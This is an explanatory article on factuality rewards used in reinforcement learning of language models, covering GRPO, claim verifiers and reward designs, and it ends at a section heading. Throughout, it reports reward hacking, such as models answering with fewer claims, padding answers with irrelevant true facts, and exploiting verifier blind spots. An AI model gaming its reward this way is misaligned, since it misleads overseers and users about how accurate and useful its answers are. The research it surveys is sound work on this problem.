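# Claim-Level Factuality Rewards in Reinforcement Learning and How They Are Gamed

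## How a factuality reward trains a language model

A claim-level factuality reward scores a language model's text by how many of its individual statements agree with evidence, such as encyclopedia articles or search results. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning to train models to state fewer falsehoods. In this form of training, a model produces many attempts at a task and shifts toward the kind that scores well. Large language models often produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, called hallucinations, and ordinary training does not reliably remove them and can even add to them. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that the usual rewards, which track how helpful an answer looks, often favour longer and more detailed answers, and that models trained on them make more false claims.

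A factuality reward should push the model in the opposite direction. But training has access only to a score from an imperfect automatic check, not to the truth, and it moves the model toward whatever raises that score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, written π(y | x), which gives the probability of answer y given prompt x. Training changes the model's parameters so that answers with high rewards become more likely and answers with low rewards become less likely. The model is given no example answers to copy. An answer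 it never samples earns no reward, so training cannot directly make that answer more likely.

Much of the recent work on factuality uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems. For each prompt, the current model samples a group of n answers; DeepSeek used 64. The reward function gives each answer a score r. The algorithm then turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

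Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from their mean. For example, if four answers have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing to it. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain from changing an answer's probability. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each answer with the prediction of a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need that network.

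Because the advantage is relative, a reward affects training only through the differences it creates within a group. *TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) gives an example with two responses to one question, the first declining to answer and the second wrong. If the reward is −1 for everything except a correct answer, both responses score −1, both advantages are zero, and the model doesn't learn which is worse. If declining scores 0 instead, the advantages become +1 and −1, and training moves the model away from the wrong answer and toward admitting ignorance.

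Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in reward. Four answers with rewards 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 get advantages of about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, so a difference of 0.01, which could easily be noise in the checking, has a stronger effect on the update than the gap of 0.2 did in the earlier example. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences stay small.

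In the standard setup, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If an answer with one false sentence still scores above its group's average, the update makes the false sentence more likely along with the rest.

### The cost of moving away from the starting model

A model that maximizes a reward without restraint tends to end up in odd places. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, describe the problem as over-optimization: the policy earns a high reward by exploiting quirks of the reward function that have nothing to do with the intended behaviour. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Training then maximizes

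average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

over prompts x and over answers y that the model samples. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. It is zero when the models agree and grows as the trained model piles probability onto answers that the reference model rarely gave. An answer that has gone from a probability of 1% to 10% contributes log 10, or about 2.3, multiplied by the weight β.

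This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r / β). With β = 0.5, if one answer scores a point more than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by e², about 7.4. With small β the factor becomes enormous, and the best-scoring answers take nearly all the probability. In practice β is small. DeepSeek set it to 0.04, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.003 for one with 4 billion. Many GRPO implementations set it to zero, which removes the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). At such values the penalty restrains the model only mildly, if at all, and the model stays near its starting point largely because training consists of a limited number of small steps. Tong Chen and colleagues also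 stopped training once a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability.

### What the reward counts

The difficulty of computing a factuality reward depends on the kind of question. Some questions are short and have one gold answer, such as the year of a battle. A grader compares the model's answer with the gold answer and marks it correct, incorrect or, if the model abstains by saying something like "I don't know", not attempted. For such questions, the reward can be a fixed score for each mark. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and adds a score for the share of true statements in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The sizes of these scores determine when guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

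A request for a biography or an explanation has no gold answer, and the response is rarely all true or all false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in biographies by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore broke each response into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "She was born in Lyon and studied law in Paris" contains two. A claim verifier, usually a search step plus a language model, then decides whether evidence supports each claim. If a response contains T claims and the verifier finds support for S of them, its factual precision is

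P = S / T

and its detail level is S itself. Support is a narrower idea than truth, since a true claim that the chosen source does not mention counts as unsupported.

Min and colleagues state that precision does not measure what an answer leaves out, and that a model can raise its score by writing less or declining more often. Their average covers only the prompts that a model answers, so ChatGPT's score of 58.3% excludes the 14.2% of prompts it declined.

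The natural complement is recall, the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the answer does contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a fraction whose denominator is the full set of relevant, correct facts, and they call that set latent because nobody has the list. The usual workaround replaces the unknown total with a fixed number K:

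R@K = min(1, S / K)

An answer with K supported claims has full recall at K, and further claims add nothing. A single score, F1 at K, combines the two as a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of its inputs:

F1@K = 2 · P · R@K / (P + R@K)

The formula does not specify how to choose K. *VERISCORE* (Song et al., 2024) uses the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison, separately for each subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, and *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) fixes K at 100. Recall at K therefore measures how many supported claims an answer contains relative to a target that often depends on what other models wrote, regardless of which facts the claims state.

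### From yardstick to training signal

Researchers built most of these measures to compare finished models. Min and colleagues had freelancers check biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography, and then built an automatic version whose estimate of a model's score came within 2 percentage points of the human score. The lower cost made it practical to train on the scores. Models had already been trained on human judgments of single errors. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), annotators marked incorrect or unverifiable facts sentence by sentence, and reward models learned from their marks. But human checking is slow, and most later work used automatic scoring.

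That work began offline, with training data that stayed fixed while the model changed. Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 people, scored each biography by its share of supported claims, and paired them, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusted the model to make the preferred texts more likely relative to the others, without computing any reward during training. On people outside the training set, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors than Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained from the same base model on human preferences.

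Lin and colleagues found that the effect of training depends on the source of the texts in the preference pairs. The Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 39.1 on FActScore before further training, and 55.4 when it was given retrieved documents to write from. Training it to prefer these retrieval-backed biographies to its unaided ones cut its score to 23.5. Training it on pairs made only from its unaided biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised its score to 41.6. They think the retrieval-backed biographies probably contained facts the model did not know, so preferring them taught it to assert unfamiliar things.

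A fixed dataset of the model's own answers still becomes outdated as training changes the model. Online methods such as GRPO sample new answers from the current model at every step and score them immediately. In DeepSeek's mathematics experiments, online and offline versions of a simpler method that trains only on correct answers did about equally well at first, but the online version did clearly better later. The advantage is less certain for factuality. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on one base model and found that the choice between online and offline training mattered little.

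The time and expense of checking claims held back online factuality training. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) judged FActScore too slow and expensive to run inside an online loop. They used it once to label a set of sample answers, giving +2 for every correct fact and −3 for every false one, then trained a reward model to predict those scores and ran PPO against the predictions. In 2025, researchers began to check the claims themselves during online training. Ren and colleagues verified statements in the model's reasoning, and Xilun Chen and colleagues made checking whole answers fast enough to score each one during training. Tong Chen and colleagues replaced the count of claims with one yes-or-no check of the full answer for contradictions.

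A factuality score used for evaluation needs to rank answers from models that were not trained to raise that score. When the same score becomes a training reward, it is applied to answers that training has pushed toward a high score, including kinds that were rare when its designers checked it.

### Three answers about a lawyer

Suppose a user asks, "Who is this little-known lawyer?", and the model samples three answers. Answer A is a full biography with 20 claims, 14 true and 6 false, and doesn't indicate which are false. Answer B makes 3 claims about the lawyer, all true. Answer C makes 20 true claims, 2 about the lawyer and 18 about the law in general. Assume that the verifier makes no mistakes and that K is 20, the value Amatya and colleagues use for biographies.

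| | Claims | True claims (detail level) | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Answer B | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Answer C | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding recall corrects one fault of precision, which on its own ranks the three-claim answer (B) above the biography (A). F1 at K = 20 reverses that order. The gap between the two scores depends on K. With Huang and Chen's value of 100, answer A would score 0.23 and answer B 0.06.

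Answer C is based on a real response. In early experiments, Xilun Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney about whom few details were readily available, offered to talk about immigration law instead, and then listed many correct facts about that. Min and colleagues' human annotators would have removed most of these claims, because they were instructed to discard irrelevant claims before checking the rest. With that step, answer C keeps 2 claims and its F1 at 20 falls to 0.18, though its precision is still 1.00. Song and colleagues' automatic pipeline has no such step and, as Amatya and colleagues point out, credits supported claims whether or not they address the question. Scored that way, answer C ties with B for the highest precision and has the highest F1, so training on either measure would make the useless answer more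 likely.

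## Checking claims automatically during training

In the example of the little-known lawyer, the verifier made no mistakes. Real claim verifiers are chains of language-model calls and searches, and online training has to run the whole chain on every sampled answer.

### From one sentence to a score

VeriScore, which Song and colleagues introduced in *VERISCORE*, starts by extracting the verifiable claims from an answer. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place identify it. Opinions, advice and hypotheticals don't qualify. A language model extracts the claims from each sentence, reading it together with the question, up to three sentences before it and one after it. Suppose an answer about the immigration attorney Leon Wildes contains the sentence "He was a brilliant lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation in the 1970s." The model leaves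 out "brilliant" because it is an opinion, and uses the neighbouring sentences to replace "he" with a name, which gives "Leon Wildes fought John Lennon's deportation in the 1970s." The claim has to make sense on its own because the later steps use it without the answer it came from.

The claim then serves as a Google query. The search returns up to ten results, each with a title, a short snippet and a link, and a second model compares them with the claim. The claim counts as supported only if the results confirm every part of it (here the person, the case and the decade) and contradict none. If the results contradict the claim or leave it undecided, it counts as unsupported. When human annotators judged 320 claims against such results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% undecided. So an "unsupported" verdict usually means that the search results didn't settle whether the claim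 was true.

After checking the last sentence, the verifier turns its verdicts into a score. FActScore and SAFE follow the same outline but differ in the details. Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. Its original version uses GPT-3.5-turbo as its language model and Google for evidence, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
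|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | All | All, minus those a model judges irrelevant | Only verifiable ones |
| Making claims stand alone | No rewriting | A separate model call for each claim | During extraction, from the neighbouring sentences |
| Evidence | Wikipedia passages | Google, with up to five model-written queries per claim | Google, with the claim as the query |
| Final score | Precision | F1 at K, with K based on the answer lengths people prefer | F1 at K, with K the median number of claims |

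These choices change the score. FActScore might split the sentence about Wildes into four claims, including "He was a brilliant lawyer", which Wikipedia is unlikely to confirm. The sentence would then score three out of four under FActScore and one out of one under VeriScore. Splitting can also count one fact many times. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor with versatile talent can yield seven claims, six of which say nearly the same thing but carry equal weight.

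Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE, and the annotators preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. Their instructions told them to favour lists with little unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce, so the result shows that VeriScore filters out such content but not that its final scores are more accurate. SAFE's lists contained some odd entries, such as "3.2 is a number".

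### The cost of checking every answer

VeriScore needs 60 calls to check an average answer in the data from *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). Such an answer has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls for verdicts. These take about 100 seconds when they run one after another. SAFE needs more calls, up to 13 for a single claim according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026): two to rewrite the claim and judge its relevance, five to write queries, five searches and one verdict.

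Cost was also a constraint. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 answers with commercial models, about $2.60 each. They then fine-tuned small open models to do the same work with no charge per call. The verifier reached an F1 of 0.84 against the human labels.

These speeds are tolerable when a researcher scores a few hundred answers from a finished model. Xilun Chen and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts with 4 answers each, or about 16,000 answers. They report that the original VeriScore takes 2 minutes per answer, so checking them one at a time would take about 22 days, with the training hardware idle for most of it.

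One version of the claim-checking pipeline saves time by running steps in parallel. Claims can be extracted from each sentence independently, so it sends all the sentences of an answer to the model at once. It then runs all the searches at the same time, and requests all the verdicts together. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 32 NVIDIA H100 GPUs extract the claims and give the verdicts. Checking an answer takes less than 5 seconds on average, so checking 16,000 answers takes at most about 22 hours, and less if the system works on several answers at once.

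Parallel processing saves time but doesn't reduce the number of calls. At 60 per answer, the run still needs about 960,000 calls, of which some 370,000 are searches. The searches would cost about $280 at the $0.75 per thousand that Rajendhran and colleagues quote. These figures are probably low, because the models of Xilun Chen and colleagues wrote around 40 claims per answer on the test sets. The GPUs cost far more than the searches. The verifier used 32, training the policy, which had only 8 billion parameters, used another 32, and sampling its answers used 8, so checking facts took 44% of the hardware. If the team had sampled 64 answers per prompt, as DeepSeek did in mathematics, checking all 256,000 answers at 5 seconds each would have taken about 15 days.

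The final evaluation used the original VeriScore with its small fine-tuned models, so the policy wasn't graded by the exact verifier it had trained against. But both verifiers follow the same steps, so a policy that exploits a weakness in those steps could score well on both.

### Sharing evidence between claims

Much of the computation comes from treating each claim separately. VeriFastScore (Rajendhran et al.) replaces the separate model calls with one. It uses each sentence of the answer as a search query, pools the snippets (about 4,000 tokens) and gives them to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, fine-tuned on VeriScore's output, which writes out the claims and their verdicts together. Its scores for single answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, and its average scores for whole language models at 0.94. GPT-4o, given three worked examples instead of training, reached a correlation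 of only 0.33 and found no claims in 29% of the answers.

Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, but their average times, 23 seconds and 104 seconds, give a ratio of about 4.5. Its individual verdicts are also less reliable. VeriFastScore found the same claim and gave the same verdict as VeriScore 66% of the time, gave a different verdict 18% of the time, and missed the claim 15% of the time. The first author also checked 401 of its claims by hand and judged 8.5% of the verdicts wrong. About three quarters of those errors marked an unsupported claim as supported. The tool missed some claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of those cases it took claims only from the last few sentences. These omissions matter more in training than in evaluation, because the policy isn't penalized for errors in parts of the answer that the verifier skips. Rajendhran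 and colleagues consider the tool too slow for reinforcement learning.

Designers can also collect the evidence in advance. To save money, *FactAlign* ran SAFE's procedure with a search over Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), which trains a model to detect misinformation in images and text, records the results of slow tools such as search and image forensics before training. GPT-5-mini works through each example five times to produce these results, and the model being trained receives them during training. This cuts the time per attempt from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds.

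This works because the items to check are fixed. A policy that writes biographies produces new claims at every step, and a stored result helps only if an earlier query matches. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) reuses a stored result when a search request is identical to an earlier one and sends all other requests to the live web. It accepts slightly outdated results to make timing more predictable, since a few slow searches can delay a whole group of answers. In claim checking, matching only identical requests would miss many repeats. Zheng and colleagues found that between 24% and 67% of the links that earlier verifiers retrieved for an answer were repeats, even though the queries were worded differently. Later sections describe two designs that avoid searching claim by claim. Binary RAR, the yes-or-no check of Tong Chen and colleagues, needs only a single pass over the answer, and some other rewards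 use a checklist of expected facts that their designers prepare before training.

Zheng and colleagues' verifier, EAVer, is a single model that decides when to search. It lists the claims in an answer, labels each with a confidence level and groups those about the same person or topic. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise, it runs one search for the group, writes a one-line summary of the evidence and uses that to judge all the claims together. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the correct verdicts beforehand.

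Verifiers were compared on answers from the VeriFastScore test set, labeled by VeriScore, and from FaStFact-Bench, labeled by human annotators. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, and false support is the share of unsupported claims that a verifier marks as supported. All scores are percentages.

| Verifier | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore set | False support, VeriFastScore set | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | False support, FaStFact-Bench |
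|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 61 | 74 | 71 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 65 | 69 | 72 | 42 |
| FActScore | 36 | 65 | 57 | 65 | 47 |
| SAFE | 107 | 63 | 64 | 62 | 66 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 63 | 55 | 61 | 50 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 71 | 38 | 65 | 36 |
| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 3 | 73 | 42 | 74 | 36 |

EAVer has the highest macro-F1 on both sets and needs a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore, or about 50,000 for the 16,000 answers in the earlier calculation. But it still accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims. VeriScore reaches only 63 on its own labels because Zheng and colleagues ran it with a different language model and fresh searches. Verdicts evidently depend a good deal on both, which is a reason for caution about every score in this field. A later section covers a human audit of VeriScore.

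EAVer judges claims without searching for evidence when it has high confidence in them. Its verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims, so its confidence is only a rough guide to when it needs to search. Zheng and colleagues counted searches but didn't report the time per answer. EAVer works through its groups in sequence, so it can't gain as much from parallel processing as VeriScore does. Zheng and colleagues tested it only as a judge of finished answers and did not train a policy against it.

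### Checking only the likeliest error

RLAC (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic), the method of Wu and colleagues, saves work by checking only a few claims. A second language model, the critic, reads each of the policy's answers and names the claim most likely to be wrong. An external verifier, in this case FActScore's Wikipedia check, then tests that claim alone. If the verifier finds the claim false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train together.

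The method rests on a simple identity. Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if claim c in answer y to prompt x is correct and 0 if it isn't. An answer is free of errors exactly when its worst claim passes:

all claims in y are correct ⇔ min over c of R(x, y, c) = 1

Finding this minimum exactly requires checking every claim, so the critic learns to predict which claim has it. The policy is trained to maximize the reward and the critic to minimize it. The reward therefore depends on whether the critic can find any error, not on how many errors there are.

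Wu and colleagues tested this on eight-sentence biographies, training on 120 people and testing on 50 others. The policy wrote 10 biographies per person in each round and the critic named four suspect claims in each, which makes 4,800 checks per round. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims, so checking them all would take about 36,000. They compared RLAC with the method of Tian and colleagues, which does check them all:

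| Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters | Factual precision | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Verification calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | none |
| Every claim checked | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

RLAC makes far fewer calls than full checking, but its gain in precision is small. That gain is probably real, since three repeated runs on a smaller model gave a precision of 0.83 for RLAC and 0.79 for full checking. However, FActScore supplied both the training signal and the test score, and the call counts exclude the compute used to run and train the critic.

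The critic also has to improve during training. An early version flagged a true statement in a biography of the scholar Amina Wadud, that she is based in the United States. The trained critic flagged a false one, that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, when the prayer had taken place in a church hall. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic in a test with a smaller policy, the policy learned to avoid the kinds of errors the critic usually flagged. Precision rose to 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 reached with a critic that kept training, but partly because the policy said less. The number of correct claims fell from 19.6 to 17.8 with the frozen critic, while it rose to 21.6 with the critic that kept training.

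### Scoring without evidence

Skipping verification takes the least computation. One way to do this is to train a reward model that reads an answer and outputs a score directly, as Kang and colleagues did to predict FActScore results. Rajendhran and colleagues tried having their model score an answer from its text and the search results, without listing claims. They abandoned this approach because accuracy was 75% on the training data but only 45% on new data. Wu and colleagues trained policies against ArmoRM, an existing reward model that judges general answer quality without verification calls. Precision rose from 0.653 to 0.723 on eight-sentence biographies, far less than with either checking method, and fell from 0.696 to 0.654 on four-sentence ones. The policy kept moving away from its starting point without becoming much more accurate, which Wu and colleagues interpret as reward hacking.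 ArmoRM was not built to judge facts, so these results are weaker evidence about reward models trained specifically for factuality.

Another way is to ask a strong language model whether each claim is true. Min and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT as the judge of biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. Human checkers found 42.5% of the claims supported. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% without reference text and 47.6% when it was given Wikipedia passages.

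Newer models do better. On FaStFact-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 without search has a higher macro-F1 than every search-based verifier in the table except EAVer. Its results on the VeriFastScore set look much worse, but that set labels a true claim unsupported whenever VeriScore's search failed to confirm it, so a judge that correctly accepts the claim is marked wrong. Even on the human labels, Opus accepted 42% of the unsupported claims and GPT-4.1 accepted 61%.

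Xilun Chen and colleagues rejected a judge without a search engine as a reward because language models hallucinate when they judge facts, just as they do when they write. The gaps in the judge's knowledge are also likely to overlap with the policy's. In the human evaluation by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The judge knows little about those obscure people without a search engine, so it is least able to catch errors on the subjects where the policy makes the most errors.

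## One reward for the whole answer or one for each claim

A verifier such as VeriScore judges every claim, but standard GRPO uses one reward per answer. Designers can average the verdicts into a single score, use them to reward or penalize separate parts of the answer, or score the answer only on whether it contains any errors. The choice determines which words the update penalizes for a mistake.

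### How one false claim affects the true ones

Suppose the model samples four biographies of Leon Wildes, each with ten claims. Three are correct. The fourth gives the wrong decade for the Lennon case, so its factual precision is 0.9. The group's mean is 0.975, and the normalized advantage is −1.73 for the flawed biography and +0.58 for each of the others. GRPO applies the −1.73 to every token of the fourth biography, so its nine true claims become less likely along with the wrong decade.

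Much of this misplaced credit cancels out. If all four biographies mention that Wildes was an immigration attorney, that claim gets +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, for a total near zero, while the wrong decade gets the full −1.73. But a true claim that appears only in the flawed biography has nothing to offset its penalty, and such claims are likely to be rarer details. If biographies with rare details also tend to contain more errors, training will suppress those details even when they are true.

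Often only a small part of an answer is wrong. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answer financial questions from supplied documents. On average, 2.8% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, yet 94.7% of groups of eight answers contained at least one hallucination. A penalty on the whole answer therefore falls mostly on text without errors.

### Rewards for single sentences

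Fine-Grained RLHF, the method of *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, was an early attempt to place the blame more exactly. The model answered questions from supplied passages, and three reward models scored its answers. One checked each part of a sentence for relevance, one checked each sentence for factual errors, and one judged whether the whole answer was complete. Each reward goes to the last token of the segment it concerns:

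rₜ = Σₖ wₖ · Rₖ(segment ending at token t) − β · log( π(aₜ) / π_ref(aₜ) )

Here aₜ is the token at position t. The weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Each sentence gets a reward of −0.5 at its final token if the factuality model classifies it as false, and +0.5 otherwise.

PPO then computes a separate advantage for each token from the rewards that come after it. A token can't influence earlier rewards, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving them out removes a source of noise without changing the average update. A true sentence therefore isn't penalized for a false one written earlier. The calculation relies on the second network that GRPO drops.

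The clearest evidence for rewarding single sentences comes from a side experiment on toxic language. Both versions used the same toxicity scorer, but one gave a single reward based on the finished text's score, while the other rewarded each sentence for how much it changed the score. The sentence rewards add up to the same total, apart from a constant, so the versions differ mainly in how the reward is distributed across the text. Sentence rewards cut toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, and the single reward cut it to 0.130. On question answering, annotators preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 30.5% of cases and that of a model trained on overall human preferences in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. That comparison is harder to interpret because the two models also learned from different kinds of human feedback.

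The three rewards balanced one another. When the relevance reward was removed, the model copied from the passages, which made its answers 76% longer. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly but ignored the passages and hallucinated.

*FactAlign* brought sentence-level credit to offline training. It builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers. FactAlign adds a second loss that treats each sentence sᵢ as an answer of its own, with the question x and the earlier sentences as its prompt:

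L = L_KTO + λ · L_fKTO, where L_fKTO = average over sentences of [ λ_f − v(x and s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) ]

The value v rises when the model makes a factual sentence more likely than the reference model does, or an unfactual one less likely. The verdicts on a sentence's own claims determine its label, and λ and λ_f are constants. When Amatya and colleagues retested the released model, it scored 2.7 points above its base model. A later section covers their attempt to retrain it. A sentence is still a coarse unit. The sentence with the wrong decade also names the right person and case, and the loss makes all of it less likely.

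### Balancing blame and credit within an answer

BALTO penalizes only the wrong words. A verifier, Qwen3.5-35B, extracts the claims in an answer, checks them against the documents supplied with the question, and quotes the smallest part of each unsupported claim that makes it wrong. If an answer states that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the figure is wrong, the penalty applies only to "11.4%". Each token then gets its own advantage:

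- Aₜ = −1 if the token is part of an error
- Aₜ = N⁻ / N⁺ if the token belongs to a supported claim
- Aₜ = 0 for all other tokens

N⁻ is the number of wrong tokens in the answer and N⁺ is the number of tokens in supported claims. In an answer with 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each wrong token gets −1 and each supported one gets +0.05, so the advantages add up to zero. The update shifts probability from the wrong tokens to the supported ones instead of lowering the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has no errors, all its advantages are zero, so adding safe claims earns nothing. These advantages replace GRPO's comparison of each answer with the rest of its group, but the clipping rule stays.

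Ning Li and colleagues compared BALTO with three other rewards, using the same verifier for all four. The first gives 1 for an answer without errors and 0 otherwise, and the second is the share of supported claims. The third, FSPO, starts from the share of supported claims but reverses the advantage of true claims in below-average answers and of false claims in above-average ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth (mixed tasks with source documents) and FinLLM-Eval (the financial questions). "Error-free" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported claims, and "as many claims" is the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer.

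| Reward | Error-free, RAGTruth | As many claims, RAGTruth | Error-free, FinLLM-Eval | As many claims, FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4 | – | 34.6 | – |
| All or nothing | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| Share of supported claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO | 73.1 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 82.0 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |

BALTO had the most error-free answers on both sets, and also on a third set of questions with deliberately altered evidence, but its lead over the share-of-claims reward on the financial questions was under one point. The verifier that supplied the training signal also produced these scores, which favours any method that learned its quirks. A separate judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, gave some independent support. In 11 of 12 settings, the other three methods' answers beat BALTO's in fewer than half of the comparisons. The column for claims counts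 false claims as well as true ones, so an answer that only drops one false claim fails that test.

The balance between rewarding supported tokens and penalizing false ones matters more than penalizing only the wrong words. When every supported token got a fixed +1, 77.4% of the financial answers had as many claims as before but only 49.6% were error-free, so the model was rewarded for padding. With no reward for supported tokens, 78.2% were error-free but only 36.1% had as many claims as before. When whole false claims were penalized instead of just the wrong words, 82.4% were error-free and 46.8% had as many claims as before.

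BALTO also depends on a good verifier. In a human check of 90 answers, about one in five of the claims the verifier flagged as hallucinated were not hallucinations. The method needs reference documents, and Ning Li and colleagues did not test it on questions that a model answers from memory, where most factuality rewards apply.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained agents on multi-turn tasks and found that, in all five repeated runs, concentrating the reward on the turns that made progress worked worse than spreading it evenly. A turn that shows progress may not be the one that caused it, whereas a wrong figure in a sentence is easy to locate.

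### The case for all or nothing

Tong Chen and colleagues instead gave the entire answer a single reward of 0 or 1 in Binary RAR. They argue that partial credit lets a model raise its score by changing its style, for example by diluting errors with filler. An answer with nine true claims and one false one has a precision of 0.90, and adding ten true claims that don't address the question raises it to 0.95. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the answer scores 0 with or without the filler. Error-free answers all score 1, so training can't favor one phrasing just because the verifier happens to find more support for it.

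The disadvantage of a single pass-or-fail reward is that long answers rarely pass. If each claim is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims is error-free 4% of the time and an answer with 10 claims 35% of the time, so the reward favours short answers. The model also has little to learn from at first. With 30 claims, about 71% of groups of eight answers would contain no error-free answer, and every advantage in those groups would be zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical advice on reinforcement learning, recommends partial credit in this situation and a binary reward when the model already succeeds sometimes.

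Binary RAR eases the problem by checking for contradictions rather than support. Its training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, Tong Chen and colleagues used the existing answer to search Google, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped the prompt if they found fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages from these pages that best match the policy's answer. Qwen3-32B then takes the question, answer and passages together and scores the answer 0 if the passages contradict any part of it and 1 otherwise.

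This takes a single model call per answer, with no claim extraction, and runs two to four times faster than VeriScore on the same kind of hardware. But it also passes claims that the passages don't mention. When annotators checked VeriScore's claims against search results, they found 42% undecided and only 3% contradicted, so the rule accepts many claims that VeriScore would reject. Omissions and "I don't know" also pass, so declining never earns less than answering. A later section covers how this affects how often the model answers.

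### What Binary RAR changed in Qwen3

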